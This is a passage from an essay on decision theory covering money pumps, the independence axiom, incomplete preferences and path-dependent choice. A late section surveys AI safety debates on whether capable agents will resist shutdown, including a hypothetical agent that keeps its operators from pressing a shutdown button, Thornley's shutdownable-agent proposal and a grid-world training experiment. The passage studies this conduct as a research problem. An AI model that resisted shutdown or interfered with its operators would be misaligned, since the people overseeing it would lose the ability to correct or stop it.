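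*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017), the dissertation in which Thoma first developed these ideas, gives a partial answer. Some people want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. An agent that takes the $3,000 when it is offered outright, but gambles after a draw, lacks this stability. Thoma thinks the agent has a reason to adopt preferences that satisfy independence only if it wants to be stable in this way. This gives independence a much narrower basis than its defenders hoped for, but it explains why the axiom appeals to people who want to be predictable to themselves.

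### The 2026 forum debate

In 2026 the argument resumed on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. The post *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before finding consistent geometries without it. The post argues that dynamic consistency protects an agent from exploitation and implies independence only if separability is added, so a resolute agent can safely reject independence. Its author thinks that much reasoning about AI safety wrongly assumes that a sufficiently rational AI would maximise expected utility.

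The post originally described sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. The sophisticated agent does this when it pays the notary. The author accepted the correction and added that it strengthens the case for resolute choice.

Another commenter described a sophisticated agent that pays repeatedly. It pays for an incentive to keep a promise, then someone adds an incentive to break the promise, and it has to pay again. But this works only if the agent never expects the next offer. Other readers pointed out that any agent can be drained of money if we assume it keeps being wrong, and the commenter agreed. An agent that knows the whole decision tree may pay the notary once, but the notary can't keep charging it.

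Thornley also said that the post had not addressed Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. The author replied that an agent can have preferences about its whole path through the tree, in which case it always wants to carry out its strategy and neither acts against its preferences nor has to change them. This is close to Machina's position, and the same doubt applies, since it isn't obvious why branches that can no longer happen should affect what the agent wants now. A further comment argued that an agent without separability gives up an available gain, because it passes up an option that it prefers in its present circumstances. This describes the agent that gambles reluctantly, but not one that sincerely prefers to gamble because of the risk it has run.

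The post's main example of an agent that rejects independence comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. On this view, an agent should maximise the rate at which its wealth grows over time. Suppose an agent is offered repeated tosses of a fair coin, where heads increases its total wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent that keeps playing will almost certainly go broke. An agent that follows ergodicity economics therefore refuses to play.

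Several commenters doubted that this has anything to do with independence, since an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth also refuses to play, and it satisfies independence. The author answered that the two approaches differ when gains add up instead of multiplying, because ergodicity economics then recommends ignoring risk, while the agent that maximises expected log wealth is still cautious. A critic replied that the difference is tiny for small bets, and that for large ones the cautious agent seems more sensible, because ignoring risk could ruin an agent. Another reader said the post needed a case in which the agent sticks to a plan that it would reject if it considered only the remaining choices. Our agent in Tree G does this, but an agent that maximises growth in a fixed environment doesn't. The author has since accepted that within any one fixed environment, the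 growth rule ranks lotteries as some expected utility rule would.

The post also defends Allais's preferences by arguing that an agent with a high chance of $1 million whatever it chooses has a safety net, so it can take more risk with the rest. But a commenter noticed that people with Allais's preferences do the opposite, playing safe when the shared part of the two lotteries is $1 million and taking the risk when it is nothing. Thornley preferred a different explanation, that missing a near-certain million is a worse outcome than merely winning nothing. If so, people with these preferences don't violate independence, though the author objected that one could excuse any choice by redescribing outcomes this way.

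### Do updateless agents violate independence?

The post finds further support in updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from a standpoint before it observes anything, and follows it whatever it observes. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant says every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about the possibilities their observations rule out. Updateless agents still care about those possibilities, so Garrabrant considers expected utility maximisation a mistake.

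In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays the $100 even after seeing tails, when it can no longer gain anything by paying.

One commenter doubted that such agents violate independence, since they can still have an ordinary utility function when they choose among policies. The example supports this objection. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent ranks the two policies by expected utility, so its ranking satisfies independence. It does violate separability, because it pays $100 that it would keep if it considered only future outcomes.

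An agent of this kind would never have the preferences we started with. Like anyone else who maximises expected utility, it would choose safely in both Tree G and Tree H or take the risk in both. An updateless agent that instead ranked its policies by Buchak's rule might violate independence, but the cause would be the rule, not its updatelessness. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, explained in the comments that it grew partly out of doubts about independence. His original version still maximised expected utility when the agent was uncertain about mathematics, but only as a placeholder until someone found the right approach.

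### What an argument from loss can establish

The notary's $10 is a loss only for an agent that wants money. Gustafsson doesn't think money is specially connected to rationality, and someone who doesn't care about having more of it isn't irrational to give it away. The $10 can be replaced with anything the agent would rather keep, but the agent must have something it would rather keep.

The agent may also never meet a notary or a dealer. Gustafsson therefore assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational agent to such a loss in some possible situation. A critic could accept that the agent makes a mistake when it pays the notary, but deny that its preferences are irrational when nobody offers to bind it.

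In a comment on the 2026 post, Steven Byrnes asked whether AI agents that follow independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a free market than those that don't. Someone replied that it depends on how we measure success, because agents that aim to maximise a given measure will do well by that measure. For example, agents that keep betting everything on the coin that gains 50% or loses 40% have the highest average wealth, but nearly all of them are broke.

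Another worry is that arguments from loss prove too much. Suppose a dealer makes an endless series of offers, each giving the agent a little more money than the last. The agent keeps its gains if it ever refuses, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting, so even an agent with impeccable preferences seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would know that accepting the first offer leads to the fee, so it ought to refuse. This answers the objection, but it doesn't tell the agent when to stop.

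Even if we accept every step so far, the argument doesn't quite lead to expected utility, because it doesn't establish continuity. The lexicographic agent from the earlier proofs, which puts avoiding the snack first, would give up a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it. Gustafsson calls this close to exploitation and thinks it probably irrational, but concedes it isn't a true money pump. He cites a ranking of this kind that never leads to a sure loss. Such an agent may pay a great deal for very little, but nobody can point to a free plan that would have left it better off in every case.

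## Avoidable loss: agents who cannot rank their options

The agent that paid the notary could rank any two lotteries, but an agent with incomplete preferences can't always do this. For some pairs, it neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. Adding a small bonus to one option may therefore leave it undecided, like the person choosing between law and music.

According to an abstract on PhilPeople, the game theorist Robert Aumann held that completeness neither describes people accurately nor has much appeal as a norm. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) takes the same view. Hammond's premises, however, require even people who can't compare two careers to choose as if they had ranked them. If incomplete preferences made an agent lose something it wants, the agent would have a reason to choose as those premises require.

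### The sweater with $5 in its pocket

Suppose the agent prefers a sweater with $5 in its pocket to the sweater alone, but can't rank either of them against the wrench. If it is offered all three at once, it will accept either the wrench or the sweater with $5. It rejects the plain sweater because the same sweater is available with $5.

In Tree J, the host first offers the sweater with $5. If the agent refuses, it chooses between the plain sweater and the wrench.

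1. Refusing can lead to the wrench, and the agent doesn't prefer the sweater with $5 to the wrench. So it may refuse.
2. The plain sweater and the wrench are now left. The agent prefers neither, so it may take either.
3. It takes the plain sweater, and goes home with something it would never have chosen from all three.

The agent knew the whole decision tree and its preferences never changed, but those preferences didn't force it to lose the $5. If it had been sure at the start that it would end up taking the plain sweater, it would have had to accept the first offer. It loses the money only if it refuses that offer while planning to take the wrench, or with no definite plan, and then picks the sweater. Philosophers call this a non-forcing money pump. The notary's was a forcing one, because the sophisticated agent's preferences left it no choice but to pay.

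These choices violate Arrow's condition. The agent accepts the wrench but not the plain sweater from the full menu, so the condition requires it to accept only the wrench from a menu of just those two. The choices satisfy Plott's weaker condition, because in his procedure the sweater with $5 is still available in the final round and eliminates the plain sweater.

The agent can protect itself by avoiding any first move that could end badly. In Tree J it would accept the sweater with $5 straight away. It then satisfies Ahmed's definition of rational choice, although it can no longer get the wrench. But this approach doesn't work in trees where every first move could end badly.

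### Two holidays

In the version of Brian Hedden's holiday puzzle that Seamus Bradley discusses in *Pick the sugar*, one box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a scuba diving holiday. On Monday you put $50 into one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one of them home. You can't rank the two holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't change that.

If all four combinations were on one menu, you would reject the two without the money. But on Monday you put the $50 in one holiday's box, and on Tuesday you choose between that holiday with the money and the other without it. You prefer neither to the other, so you may put the money in the safari box and then go scuba diving without it, when you could have gone scuba diving with $50. The same kind of loss can follow if you put the money in the other box, so someone with these preferences fails Ahmed's test, even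 though the agent in Tree J passes it.

Bradley finds three attractive claims here that can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- If you prefer nothing else on offer to an option, you may choose it.
- You may not take the box without the money.

Hedden seems to reject the last claim and allow you to leave the $50 behind. Adam Elga and Martin Peterson reject the first. Bradley thinks that incomplete preferences are possible and that leaving the money behind is plainly irrational, so he looks for a theory without the second claim. Such a theory has to explain how an option can be wrong when no available option is better.

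### Two bets

Elga's own example, from 2010, concerns beliefs. An agent knows that it will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it stays dry. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. An agent that takes both gains $5 whatever the weather.

If the probability of rain is p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars and the second is worth 25p − 10. The first is worth taking if p is below 60%, and the second if p is above 40%. Every probability satisfies at least one of these conditions, so an agent that has a single probability for rain and values money in proportion to its amount will never refuse both bets.

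Now suppose the agent's evidence is too poor for a single number, and it considers every probability from 20% to 80% reasonable.

| Bets accepted | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value if p = 20% | Expected value if p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | −$10 | $15 | $10 | −$5 |
| Second only | $15 | −$10 | −$5 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

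Suppose it follows Levi's rule and accepts anything that is best under at least one probability in its range. Choosing from all four rows at once, it would reject only "neither", which is always $5 worse than "both". When the bets are offered in sequence, it may refuse the first, because taking only the second is the best plan if p is 80%. It may then refuse the second too, because that bet is worse than nothing if p is 20%. If it does, it ends up with "neither", the only option it would have rejected at the start. This has the same structure as Tree J, with "both" as the sweater with $5, "neither" as the plain sweater and the second bet as the wrench.

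No single probability justifies both refusals. Refusing the first bet makes sense only if the probability is at least 60%, and refusing the second only if it is at most 40%, so the agent uses one end of its range and then the other. An agent with a range from 45% to 55% would be safe from these bets, but not from others. If each bet pays $10.50 instead of $15, a range from 48% to 52% is wide enough for the agent to refuse both.

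The trouble comes from the missing ranking, not just from the range. An agent that judges every option by its worst expected value can rank all four rows. If it considers each bet in isolation, it refuses both, since each has a worst expected value of −$5. If it looks ahead, it sees that after refusing the first bet it would refuse the second and get nothing, but after accepting the first it would accept the second to guarantee itself $5. So it accepts both. An agent that follows Levi's rule can't use foresight this way, because it can't predict which of two permitted choices it will make.

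Elga concludes that a rational agent must have a single probability for rain. A less drastic remedy is for the agent to stick to one end of its range. Sarah Moss proposes that people who can't rank their options decide by identifying with one of the complete rankings compatible with their attitudes, and J. Robert G. Williams favours a view on which making a choice rules out the rankings that would make that choice wrong. After refusing the first bet, our agent would then discard every probability below 60% and accept the second, which saves the $5. But it is odd for an agent to become more confident of rain because it has turned down a bet on dry weather.

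### Remembering what one has refused

Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) proposes a remedy that doesn't change the agent's beliefs or preferences: the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In Tree J, once it has refused the sweater with $5, it no longer accepts the plain sweater, so it takes the wrench. In the holiday puzzle, it takes the box with the money. With bets, the agent has to compare whole plans. If it refuses the first bet, it has turned down the plan of taking both. Taking neither is $5 worse than that plan, so it must take the second bet.

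The agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose the policy excludes Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Refusing X could therefore only lead to something worse, so an agent with foresight would not have refused it.

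The policy can fail when the agent doesn't know what it will be offered. Suppose the agent refuses the sweater with $5 because it expects to be offered a wrench, but the host then offers only a plain sweater or a snack. If the agent likes both less than what it refused, the policy forbids both. Thornley would blame this on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. Peterson had made a related complaint that planning can't help people who don't foresee the second choice. Bradley gives this complaint little weight, since it isn't clear that agents must be consistent about choices they didn't expect to face. Memory does help some of these people. For example, someone who puts $50 in a box without knowing about Tuesday's choice can still remember on Tuesday that the money could have gone in the other box.

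An agent that follows the policy can reach either the wrench or the sweater with $5 from Tree J, as it could from the flat menu, so the policy restores tree-shape irrelevance. But the agent gives up separability, because what it accepts on the second occasion depends on what it refused on the first.

### Should a refused offer still count?

Elga objects to Thornley's policy on the grounds that rationality shouldn't demand different things of people with the same present preferences and options. Two people might both have to choose on Tuesday between a safari with $50 and a scuba holiday without it. One of them added the $50 to the safari herself on Monday, and the other has only just arrived. Under Thornley's policy, the first has to take the safari, while the second may take either.

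One could answer that "scuba diving after putting the money with the safari" is a different outcome from "scuba diving". Bradley doubts that this helps, since the two differ only in their history. The answer is unnecessary for anyone who rejects separability, and those who accept it have no reason to value the two outcomes differently.

Hedden defends separability on the grounds that what it is rational to do depends only on one's current state of mind. A better reply to him is that the woman remembers placing the money and still prefers scuba diving with $50 to scuba diving without it. Both the memory and the preference are part of her mind on Tuesday, so a rule that uses them is consistent with Hedden's starting point. To defend separability, he would have to add that a preference about something now out of reach gives her no reason to act, which is much closer to separability itself than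 to a general idea about minds.

Gustafsson discusses a money pump with the same structure, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang and also depends on separability. He objects that a resolute agent acts against its own preference, but that objection doesn't apply here, because an agent that takes the wrench over the plain sweater isn't acting against any preference.

His objection that a lost opportunity shouldn't influence the agent applies with less force here. People who let sunk costs sway them give up something they would now rather have. Our agent has to pick one of two presents, and it loses nothing by its own standards if it chooses based on what it remembers. It is still strange that a newcomer is permitted to take the plain sweater and our agent is not. A defender of the policy can reply that taking the sweater is not a mistake in itself, but it completes a combination of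 choices that is a mistake, and the second choice is the last chance to avoid it.

The case for considering past offers is therefore stronger here than it was for agents who violate independence. But the reply shows only that the policy is harmless. An agent that ignores the policy still hasn't gone against its preferences at either step, and a theorist like Hedden can hold that it merely had bad luck in picking.

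### Will artificial agents complete their preferences?

Thornley can set part of this dispute aside because he wants to predict how capable artificial agents will behave, whereas Gustafsson wants to establish what rationality requires. For Thornley's prediction, it is enough that the agent can follow the policy and loses nothing by doing so.

He was responding to an argument common in writing on AI safety. It starts from supposed theorems that any agent will follow a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Its proponents infer that capable agents will maximise expected utility, because they will avoid dominated strategies. They often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

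Thornley checked the theorems that these writers cite and found none with that content. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when it can be represented as maximising expected utility, but their theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness. If a capable agent can safely leave some options unranked, that undermines the whole argument.

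Thornley also hopes to use such gaps. He has proposed building artificial agents that have no preference between futures in which they are shut down at different times. Such an agent could still prefer one way of spending its time to another, but it would have no reason to give anything up to make its shutdown later or earlier.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps in a system's preferences would tend to close. In their example, a system has a mushroom pizza and prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but can't rank anchovy against either. They pictured the system as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Someone offers it an anchovy pizza for its mushroom one, and would then offer pepperoni for the anchovy. A member who dislikes anchovy vetoes the first trade, so the system keeps the mushroom pizza when it could have had pepperoni. The members would do better to agree in advance,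 perhaps with some randomisation, to let certain trades through. Since such agreements work like additional preferences, Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the system will tend to complete its preferences, and that an agent which avoids dominated strategies will maximise utility.

Thornley replied that the loss results from the veto rule, under which an agent considers only the trade on offer. An agent that looks ahead sees that it can get from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps. Because it prefers pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom pizza. It accepts the anchovy, and may then stop there or go on to pepperoni. It needs no agreement or new preference to do this. An agent that doesn't look ahead does lose out, but it never finds out about the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no motive to change.

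Wentworth and Lorell had allowed for this in their original argument, where the motive and the foresight come from a designer or a training process, not from the agent, whose preferences are filled in beforehand. Replying to Thornley, Wentworth added that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees don't show this uncertainty.

Thornley also showed that a designer who fills a gap doesn't always reduce the danger. Suppose an agent that doesn't look ahead must choose between a sweater and a wrench. In half of all cases, it could later have exchanged the wrench for a sweater with $5, so it loses by taking the sweater. In the other half, it could have exchanged the sweater for a wrench with $5, so it loses by taking the wrench. If it takes the sweater with probability p, its chance of losing out is

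0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A designer who makes it always prefer one of them achieves nothing. If the first kind of case has a probability of 60%, an agent that always takes the wrench loses out only 40% of the time, but to do better than that it has to look ahead, and then it no longer needs the extra preference.

Uncertainty about future trades is easier to handle. The agent can treat an uncertain later offer as a lottery and compare it with what it has now. If taking anchovy gives the agent an even chance of a pepperoni offer that it would accept, taking anchovy amounts to a lottery with equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy. The agent may also be unable to rank this lottery against mushroom, but then neither choice is dominated.

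Thornley conceded a different weakness. An agent usually resists having its preferences reversed, because its future self would then make choices that look bad to it now. It has no such reason to resist gaining a preference between options it can't rank. If it can't rank the sweater against the wrench and comes to prefer the sweater, it will choose the sweater, which it doesn't mind now. So nothing obvious prevents the agent from completing its preferences, even if nothing pushes it to do so. He called this a serious limitation for a proposal that depends on those preferences staying incomplete.

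### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea of remembering refused options into a general rule and proves that it works. Petersen requires only that preferences contain no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. This condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is weaker than transitivity.

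The rule builds on strong maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent that follows strong maximality first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to eliminate. Suppose the agent considers a snack exactly as good as the plain sweater but has never compared the snack with the sweater with $5. Under the more usual rule, which eliminates only options that are worse than another, the agent could choose the snack from a menu of all three. Under strong maximality, it eliminates the plain sweater because it prefers the sweater with $5, and then eliminates the snack because it considers the snack exactly as good as the plain sweater.

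Petersen's own rule, dynamic strong maximality, applies this to plans. A plan is permissible at a choice point if and only if

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available there, and
- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

At the second choice in Tree J, the plain sweater and the wrench both satisfy (a). But of the two, only the wrench was acceptable at the start, when the sweater with $5 was also available. The plain sweater therefore fails (b), and the agent takes the wrench. Because (b) only breaks ties between plans that the agent already finds acceptable, it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. It also compares only plans that are still available, so the agent always has something it may choose, even after an unpleasant surprise.

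Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves that his rule makes agents invulnerable under each of the usual approaches to later choices:

- **Naive agents** that make a fresh plan at every step can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes of a tree without chance events, and no others. With chance events, the result also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
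- **Sophisticated agents** that work backward don't need that restriction. The rule works for them even when a predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's plans. Strong maximality without clause (b) is not enough.
- **Resolute agents** carry out a plan that was acceptable at the start, so they need no separate proof.

With chance events, the proofs also assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree.

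Hammond's formula, C\*(T) = C(T\*), holds for naive agents that can't rank their options when no chance is involved. Tree-shape irrelevance is therefore compatible with incomplete preferences. Hammond's proof of completeness depends on separability, which clause (b) violates. Petersen's forthcoming *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* (the title listed on PhilPeople) characterises the most permissive choice rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

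### Does the rule gradually fill the gaps?

An agent that remembers its refusals has fewer and fewer options open to it. After enough choices, it might behave just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs when an agent knows its decision tree, or at least has probabilities for how the tree may continue. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the water instead, so its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay. Similarly, the agent in Tree J is bound to take the wrench after refusing the sweater with $5, but at the start it was free to end up with either. Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

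He does prove theorems about agents whose decision trees gain unexpected branches. If the new branches lead only to outcomes that were already available, the agent can choose between them as freely as before. New outcomes can restrict its choices. Suppose the agent thinks its only options are the sweater with $5 and the wrench, and it takes the wrench. It then learns it can swap the wrench for a plain sweater. It can't rank these two, but since it could have had the sweater with $5, it must keep the wrench and from then on behave as if it preferred the wrench to the plain sweater.

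Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose all outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. In trees without chance events, however they grow, the agent always remains free to choose among the best outcomes of each class, so at least as many outcomes stay open as there are classes. For example, if sweaters form one class and wrenches another, the agent can always choose between the best sweater and the best wrench.

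The theorem's assumption that such classes exist is a strong one. Our agent can't rank a plain sweater against a wrench, but it would surely prefer a sweater with $1,000 in its pocket to both. The sweater with $1,000 then belongs in the same class as each of them, so the plain sweater and the wrench should also share a class, although the agent can't compare them. The limit therefore doesn't cover agents who can rank such options once enough money is added to one of them, and that probably includes most people. It suits Thornley's proposal better, because his agents are supposed to have no preference between shutdown times, however much one of them offers.

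Wentworth was not persuaded. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once instead of gradually. If one permissible plan ends with somebody pressing the shutdown button and another ends with nobody pressing it, the agent might pick one and then prevent its operators from changing the result. He thought safety depends on what the agent actually does, not on how many plans it would have found acceptable.

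Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and that Thornley's further requirements are also needed. But he denied that the agent has complete preferences even at the start. Suppose it takes the wrench when the sweater with $5 is also available. If we conclude that it considers the two equally good, we will predict that it would always take a wrench with $5 over a sweater with $5. If it sometimes takes the sweater instead, only an incomplete ranking correctly predicts its behaviour on both menus.

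Another participant made the same point with a version of the pizza example. An agent chooses between A and B. If it chooses B, it can then exchange B for A+, which it prefers to A but can't rank against B. Since it will never settle for A, it always chooses B first. If A is a future in which someone presses the button and B is one in which nobody does, the agent reliably acts to keep the button unpressed, at least for a while. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B and has no reason to favour one of them. That is true of the final outcomes, but it may not reassure operators who want to use the button in the meantime.

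By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that the agent avoids dominated strategies. They disagreed about whether an observer who saw only its choices, including what it would give up to influence the button, would still find a gap in its preferences. Petersen's theorems don't settle this, because he had not yet worked out how his rule combines with Thornley's other requirements.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tried to train a gap into simple agents. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to postpone their own shutdown and so lengthen the episode. The reward for collecting coins shrank whenever an agent repeated an episode length it had already chosen in the same series. The agents learned to collect coins effectively within each length and to choose between lengths at random. An agent that had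 no preference between shutdown times, but did have preferences about how to use the time, would be expected to behave this way. But an agent that was indifferent between the lengths would also choose at random. The agents also never faced a sequence of trades like the one with the pizzas, so the experiment doesn't test whether a gap would persist through one.

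## Cases in which the path seems to matter

The agents who lost money cared only about what they ended up with. But people often also care how they got it, and sometimes that seems reasonable.

Suppose the host is a friend who knitted the sweater herself, and the agent would rather have the wrench. If all three presents are on a table and she tells the agent to take whatever is useful, it takes the wrench. In Tree B, she offers the sweater first. The agent would have to refuse it to her face to get the wrench, so it accepts the sweater.

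If an outcome is just a present, this agent violates tree-shape irrelevance. It also violates Ahmed's half of the principle, because it takes a sweater it would not have chosen from a flat menu of all three presents. Yet its choices from flat menus follow a ranking, with the wrench first, the sweater second and the snack last. Separability also holds, because if the agent had refused the sweater, it would have taken the wrench over the snack, as it would have done if she had never offered a sweater.

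Separability fails if we change the agent's tastes slightly. Suppose the agent likes the snack best and would take it if the giver offered only the snack and the wrench. Turning down a hand-knitted sweater for a snack is more insulting than turning it down for a tool, so after refusing the sweater, the agent takes the wrench. The agent can't undo the refusal, but its next choice still affects how she will understand that refusal.

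Hammond would count the insult as part of the outcome. The conflict with his principles is easier to see if we leave such things out for now.

### One treat and two children

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a fair coin to decide who gets it than give it directly to either child. If utility depends only on who gets the treat, the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, which can't be higher than both. So her preferences violate independence, and she must break one of Hammond's premises.

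Suppose the coin lands heads, which was meant to give Abbie the treat. The mother now has the same options she started with: give the treat to Abbie, give it to Ben or toss again. If she satisfied separability, she would keep tossing for as long as the tree allowed. Instead she gives Abbie the treat, which violates separability. Dynamic consistency and tree-shape irrelevance both hold, because she has carried out her plan and given each child the even chance she wanted.

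If Abbie wins the toss, Ben might ask why tossing a coin was better than giving her the treat a minute ago but isn't now. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would be unfair to Abbie because it would leave her with an overall chance of one quarter and Ben with three quarters. This assumes that the mother would have given Ben the treat without tossing again if he had won the first toss. If she always tossed twice and counted only the second toss, both children would still have an even chance, and she would wrong Abbie only if she had told them that the first toss would decide. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention an explanation that covers this case. Abbie owns the treat once she has won it, so Ben no longer has a claim.

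One explanation of why the mother prefers to toss a coin for the treat is that chances have diminishing marginal value. A half chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself, so giving each child a half chance does more good than giving one child certainty. This also gives her a reason not to look at how the coin has landed before she decides which side stands for which child, because once she knows, she can no longer use it to be fair. Her looking away is not odd, although critics of such preferences take an aversion to free information as a sign of irrationality.

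Fairness is harder to defend when it leaves less to give out. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a choice among three people, which we can adapt to this family. The mother can give a whole treat to a third child, Cleo, or toss a coin to decide whether Abbie or Ben gets a treat with a small bite missing. However the coin lands, the winner gets less than Cleo would have. But tossing the coin gives two children a chance, so the mother may prefer it.

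After the toss, she could still give Cleo the whole treat. If she looks only at what is left to gain, she will do so, and the toss will have been pointless. If she foresees this, she won't toss at all. Bradley and Stefánsson think she can avoid both outcomes. If having a chance is good in itself, the toss has already benefited Abbie and Ben, and ignoring its result would take that benefit away. She therefore has a reason to stick to her plan after the coin lands. Rabinowicz calls this reasoning wise choice.

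This is convincing for Abbie, who won, but it is less clear what benefit Ben still has that his mother could take away. The question matters more when being fair can mean losing more than a bite. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (Bradley, 2009) discusses a case in which you can save either two strangers or one. John Taurek argued that you should flip a coin, because this gives all three a 50% chance of survival and treats each with proper respect. If the coin favours the one, an extra person dies for the sake of that chance, so someone can approve of the mother's toss and still reject Taurek's.

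### The guest who leaves the last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if there are two in the basket, but politely takes nothing if only one is left. Another guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when there are small, medium and large slices, but the small one when there are only small and medium.

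Both guests violate alpha, a condition of consistency across menus which requires that an acceptable option remain acceptable when other options disappear. Suppose the second guest faces a tree in which the host first offers him the large slice and, if he refuses it, lets him choose between the other two. At the start, he wants the medium slice. If he treats the second choice as a new one, he takes the small slice and violates tree-shape irrelevance. If he still takes the refused large slice into account and chooses the medium one, he violates separability.

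Whether it is more polite for the guest to take the medium slice or the small one depends on where the large slice went. If another guest is eating it, he can politely take the medium slice. If the host put it back in the fridge and the other guest will get whatever he leaves, he should take the small one. So the slices he could once have had affect which choice is polite only when they affect what other people get.

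Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing their aims, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, formalize this by representing a norm as a list of options that one may not take from particular menus. A person is then rational if they choose the best of the permitted options according to a single ranking. The first guest ranks an apple above nothing, and her norm only forbids taking the last apple.

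On this account, her choices are orderly. But the explanation is informative only if we know the norm independently of those choices. Otherwise, we could explain any behaviour by inventing a norm that forbade the person to take whatever they didn't choose.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguishes two kinds of outcome. A culmination outcome includes only the final result, such as having an apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it. Sen argues that people may care about this process, including who makes the choice. For example, a guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads him to the most comfortable chair but embarrassed to head for it himself.

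Suppose this guest can either let the host seat him, knowing that she will give him the best chair, or choose for himself between that chair and a hard bench. He lets her seat him and gets the chair. In a single choice between the chair and the bench, he would have taken the bench, so he violates tree-shape irrelevance. A critic might object that letting her choose, when he knows what she will choose, amounts to taking the chair himself, though more politely.

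In Sen's other well-known example, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays at home. This also violates alpha, but Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, distinguish it from the cake example. The guest offered cake follows a rule of manners whose application depends on the menu, whereas the person invited to tea learns something about the acquaintance from the menu.

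An agent who knows the whole tree knows about the cocaine from the beginning, so it stays at home whatever the order of the offers. This is consistent with tree-shape irrelevance. Separability seems to fail because the agent's beliefs about the household differ between two situations. It would accept tea if nobody had mentioned cocaine, but would still refuse tea after the acquaintance had put the cocaine away. Hammond's trees can represent this difference as an uncertain fact that the offer helps to settle, so the remaining trees are not really the same.

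### Theft, promises and rescues

An honest agent that prefers a wrench to a snack takes the wrench if a host offers both. If the host offers only the snack, but a neighbour has left a wrench on an open windowsill, the agent takes the snack. If outcomes are just objects, the two problems have the same outcomes, so the agent violates tree-shape irrelevance. Neither problem has a second stage, so the order of the offers doesn't cause the violation. Under Hammond's formula, a gift and a theft are equivalent unless the outcome includes more than the wrench.

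Keeping a promise can also violate separability. Suppose the agent likes the wrench best and the snack least. It can take the snack now, or it can promise the host to leave the wrench for her brother and then choose alone between the wrench and the sweater. The agent promises and takes the sweater. It would have taken the wrench if she had offered those two without asking for a promise, so separability fails. It would also have taken the wrench from a flat menu of all three, so tree-shape irrelevance fails too.

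This agent is resolute, like McClennen's, but it has a better reason to be, because the brother is counting on the wrench. An agent that abandons a private plan lets nobody else down.

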